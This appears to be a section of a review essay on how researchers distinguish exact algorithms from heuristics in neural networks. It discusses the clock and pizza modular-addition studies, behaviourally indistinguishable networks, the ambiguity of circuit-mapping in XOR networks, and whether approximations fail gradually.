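A system can also match people's choices without using the information people use. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. However, it often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't rely on what the instructions mean.

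### Two error-free ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, a task with only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs. The two networks they examined most closely were both perfectly accurate but appeared to use different algorithms.

Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The "clock" algorithm then works as follows:

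1. Add the two angles. Here they make 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30.
2. Score every possible answer by how close its angle is to the result. The answer 1, at 30 degrees, scores highest.

The "pizza" algorithm never adds the angles directly:

1. Find the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, it lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge.
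2. Double the direction to 30 degrees and keep the distance from the centre.
3. Score every answer by how close its angle is to 30 degrees, multiplied by that distance.

Doubling works because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is at 195 degrees, opposite 15, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is again the position of 1. The lines for different sums divide the disc like slices of pizza.

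The clock algorithm must multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer can do this with attention, which lets one token affect how heavily the network weights another. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in one network so that it always weighted both numbers equally. That network appeared to use the pizza algorithm, while the network with ordinary attention appeared to use the clock algorithm.

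For the sum of *a* and *b*, with *w* for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for a possible answer *c* are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula doesn't depend on *c*, so it normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, but it changes the score of the right answer.

| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Clock score | Pizza score |
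| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and every answer scores 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also use several circles with different spacings, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another. This is how a network using the pizza algorithm can avoid all errors.

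The two networks still differed in how they scored the right answer. In the pizza network, that score depended strongly on *a* − *b*. Among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, it varied only 0.17 times as much as it did across all pairs, compared with 0.85 times in the clock network.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced each network's number codes to a single circle, which exposed a pattern of errors that neither network had shown when intact. Restricted to one of its circles, the pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

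### How different are clock and pizza?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had compared. They grouped the neurons that responded to the same circle and studied each group as a whole. In both of the designs from the earlier comparison, activity in the first layer of neurons usually formed a flat disc, the shape that pizza's midpoints fill. They found the same disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They conclude that the clock algorithm, as originally described, does not arise naturally and that both designs use the same method.

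Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that the earlier tests did not always tell the two designs apart. This is only a weak objection to the tests, because they were meant to separate algorithms, and the designs' results should overlap if both can learn the same one. The designs still differed considerably on average in one test, which measures whether a small change to either number's code affects the scores in the same way. The shared disc is good evidence of a common first step, but the difference in test results still needs an explanation. They suggest that ordinary attention adds a weak form of multiplication, which would make the difference one of degree.

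The answer also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both networks as combining several partial results, roughly as you can identify a number from its remainders. At that level of detail, the two share an algorithm even if one multiplies and the other takes absolute values. A claim of strong equivalence therefore has to state the level of detail at which the systems are supposed to match.

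Part of the pizza explanation rests on input-output evidence. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues tried every possible input and checked the outputs to confirm that the neurons double the angle. This shows what that part of the network computes, but a further study was needed to investigate how.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms into transformers by hand, so they knew which algorithm each network used. Each algorithm checked whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each network, all at least 96% accurate, and tested whether a network's internal activity was more like that of its own variants than that of another network. On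 a scale where 1 means the activity cannot be used to tell two networks apart, the sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting methods. Researchers can therefore use internal activity to detect broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches, at least when they know which variants share an algorithm.

### Response times and growing difficulty

The time a system takes can distinguish between procedures that never make mistakes. To check a list of *n* numbers for duplicates, one program might sort it by repeatedly finding the smallest number left, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. Another might tick each number off on a chart, which takes *n* steps. Going from 10 numbers to 20 raises the number of comparisons from 45 to 190 and the number of ticks from 10 to 20. If every step takes equally long, the first program takes about four times as long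 as before and the second takes twice as long.

Such a result would be evidence against this sorting method, but not against all sorting methods, because some are faster. This inference also assumes that the system works one step at a time. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, the time it takes to produce a single token is weak evidence of which algorithm it uses.

Accuracy can provide similar evidence when the steps are prone to slips. With a 1% chance of a slip at each step, the counter would get 90% of 10-number lists and 82% of 20-number lists right, while the sorter would get 64% and 15% right. A more careful sorter, with a slip rate of about 0.1%, would match the counter's 82% on the longer lists but get 95% of the shorter ones right. Distinguishing this sorter from the counter therefore requires testing both lengths.

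### When no number of trials is enough

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks that cannot be told apart by their behaviour. One is recurrent, meaning that its units feed back into one another. Each of its four units reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units are noisy and do this correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85.

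The other network is a chain with no feedback. Its first unit switches on or off at random at every update, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697.

The experimenter sets the first unit on or off and reads an output two updates later. In the recurrent network, the signal reaches the first unit again through the other three. Their own starting states each count twice and cancel out, so the output matches the input unless an odd number of the four noisy steps go wrong. In the chain, the signal passes through two noisy copies. The probabilities that the output matches the input are:

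recurrent: ½ · (1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) = 0.578

chain: ½ · (1 + 0.394 × 0.394) = 0.578

Each factor is twice the probability that a step goes right, minus 1. He and colleagues chose the chain's reliability to make the two results equal. Every trial therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so running more trials adds no evidence.

Recording from interior units can distinguish computations that inputs and outputs cannot. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, readings from one interior unit should reach a likelihood ratio of 20 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units would take about four trials.

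The two networks are equivalent only at this delay. After four updates, the recurrent network's output would still match the input 51.2% of the time, while the chain's would match only by chance, because random states would have replaced the original signal. This difference is so small that an experimenter would need about 10,000 error-free trials to expect a likelihood ratio of 20. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feedback-free equivalent at any delay the experimenter chooses, but testing at a different delay or recording internal activity may distinguish the two.

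They also derive a minimum cost for establishing a claim about how a system works:

number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D* is the average evidence per trial, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, that distinguishes the system from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the experiment needs at least 300 trials on average. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough.

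The figure of 17 trials applies to choosing between two known networks. Ruling out every network without feedback is harder, because one of them may resemble the recurrent network more closely than this chain does. Even if the experimenter records the state one update later, networks that differ only in an unrecorded unit give identical data.

He and colleagues applied the same approach to a small language model, Pythia-160m, using ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, where the right ending is the name mentioned only once. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate. They then replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with those from a sentence that had the other name as its answer, and checked whether the model's answer switched. In two runs, replacing the output of a single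 head switched the answer more than 90% of the time. Four runs needed two heads, three needed three, and the smallest set found in the last run had five.

This shows that the answer reaches the output through different numbers of heads, but not that the models use different algorithms, since one algorithm could be spread over several heads. Internal tests are also subject to sampling error. In the GPT-2 models that He et al. studied, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly accepted a set of heads 38% of the time when the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold.

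### Too many explanations inside one network

Complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first input is true and the second false, or the reverse, and accepts either case.

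Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for units that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. A mapping from steps to units was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the matching units in the network. They found 159 perfect mappings, not counting redundant ones, and each algorithm was supported by some of them.

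Starting from the network instead of the algorithms also failed to single out one explanation. This search found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. A unit's meaning can depend on where the researcher draws the line between "off" and "on". Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes OR if the line is at 0.3 and AND if it is at 0.7.

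Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. These results leave it unclear what to expect of language models, which are much larger but also learn many more tasks.

The result is less of a problem for telling heuristics from exact procedures than it looks from the numbers. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every candidate algorithm gets all four right. Many of the mappings also differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. The experiment shows that these tests can fail to distinguish between exact algorithms, but not that a heuristic that gives wrong answers would pass them, since a perfect match has to reproduce the network's answers.

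Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's activity, including the parts it leaves out, or checking it against several kinds of evidence.

### Do approximations fail gradually and rules suddenly?

If approximations and exact rules failed in visibly different ways, an observer might be able to tell them apart without looking inside the system. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a system that relies on a fitted approximation gets gradually worse as inputs move away from its training data, while a system that executes a definite structure fails discretely, because a wrong structure is "wrong everywhere in the same way".

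Their example of a gradual failure is a network trained to compute *x*² for values between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a common type of network continues in a straight line, roughly 6*x* − 9. The error is then (*x* − 3)², which is 1 at *x* = 4 and 9 at *x* = 6. But the same type of network can learn |*x*| exactly and extend it without error, because |*x*| consists of straight lines.

The smaller-from-larger bug in subtraction tests the other half of the claim. The pupil always follows the same definite procedure, but it gives the right answer whenever no column needs borrowing. For random subtractions with the larger number on top, the pupil's accuracy would be:

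| Range of numbers | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | 100% |
| 0 to 99 | 60% |
| 0 to 999 | 33% |
| 0 to 9,999 | 18% |

The failure looks discrete only when the tester examines individual columns. From this table alone, someone might think the pupil was using an approximation that got worse on unfamiliar lengths. Rocha and colleagues are right that the fault is the same everywhere, but the errors it causes vary, and accuracy can still fall gradually.

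Wen and colleagues' noisy carry model combines the two patterns. The chance of a wrong carry rises smoothly as the carry potential approaches a whole number, but each mistake changes the carry by a whole unit. A sum of familiar length can therefore be harder than a longer one.

A heuristic can fail suddenly. Someone who compares only the numerals will correctly say that 0.9 cm is shorter than 1 m, but will wrongly say that 1.1 cm is longer. They will be wrong up to 100 cm and right again above it. A sudden failure is therefore not a sign of exact computation. This doesn't contradict Rocha and colleagues, who could describe the heuristic as a definite structure that happens to be wrong. Their criterion separates fitted approximations from executed rules, and an executed rule can be a heuristic.

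Even that distinction may be impossible to see from inputs and outputs alone. Rocha and colleagues themselves note that a fitted network can have a threshold that turns its graded score into a definite label. As an input changes, the score may change gradually while the label flips, so an observer who sees only labels would see a discrete failure.

When a model compares lengths in centimetres with 1 m, the length at which its answer changes is more useful than how suddenly its accuracy falls. A model that converts the units imprecisely should switch from "shorter" to "longer" near 100 cm, while one that compares only the numerals should switch at 1 cm.
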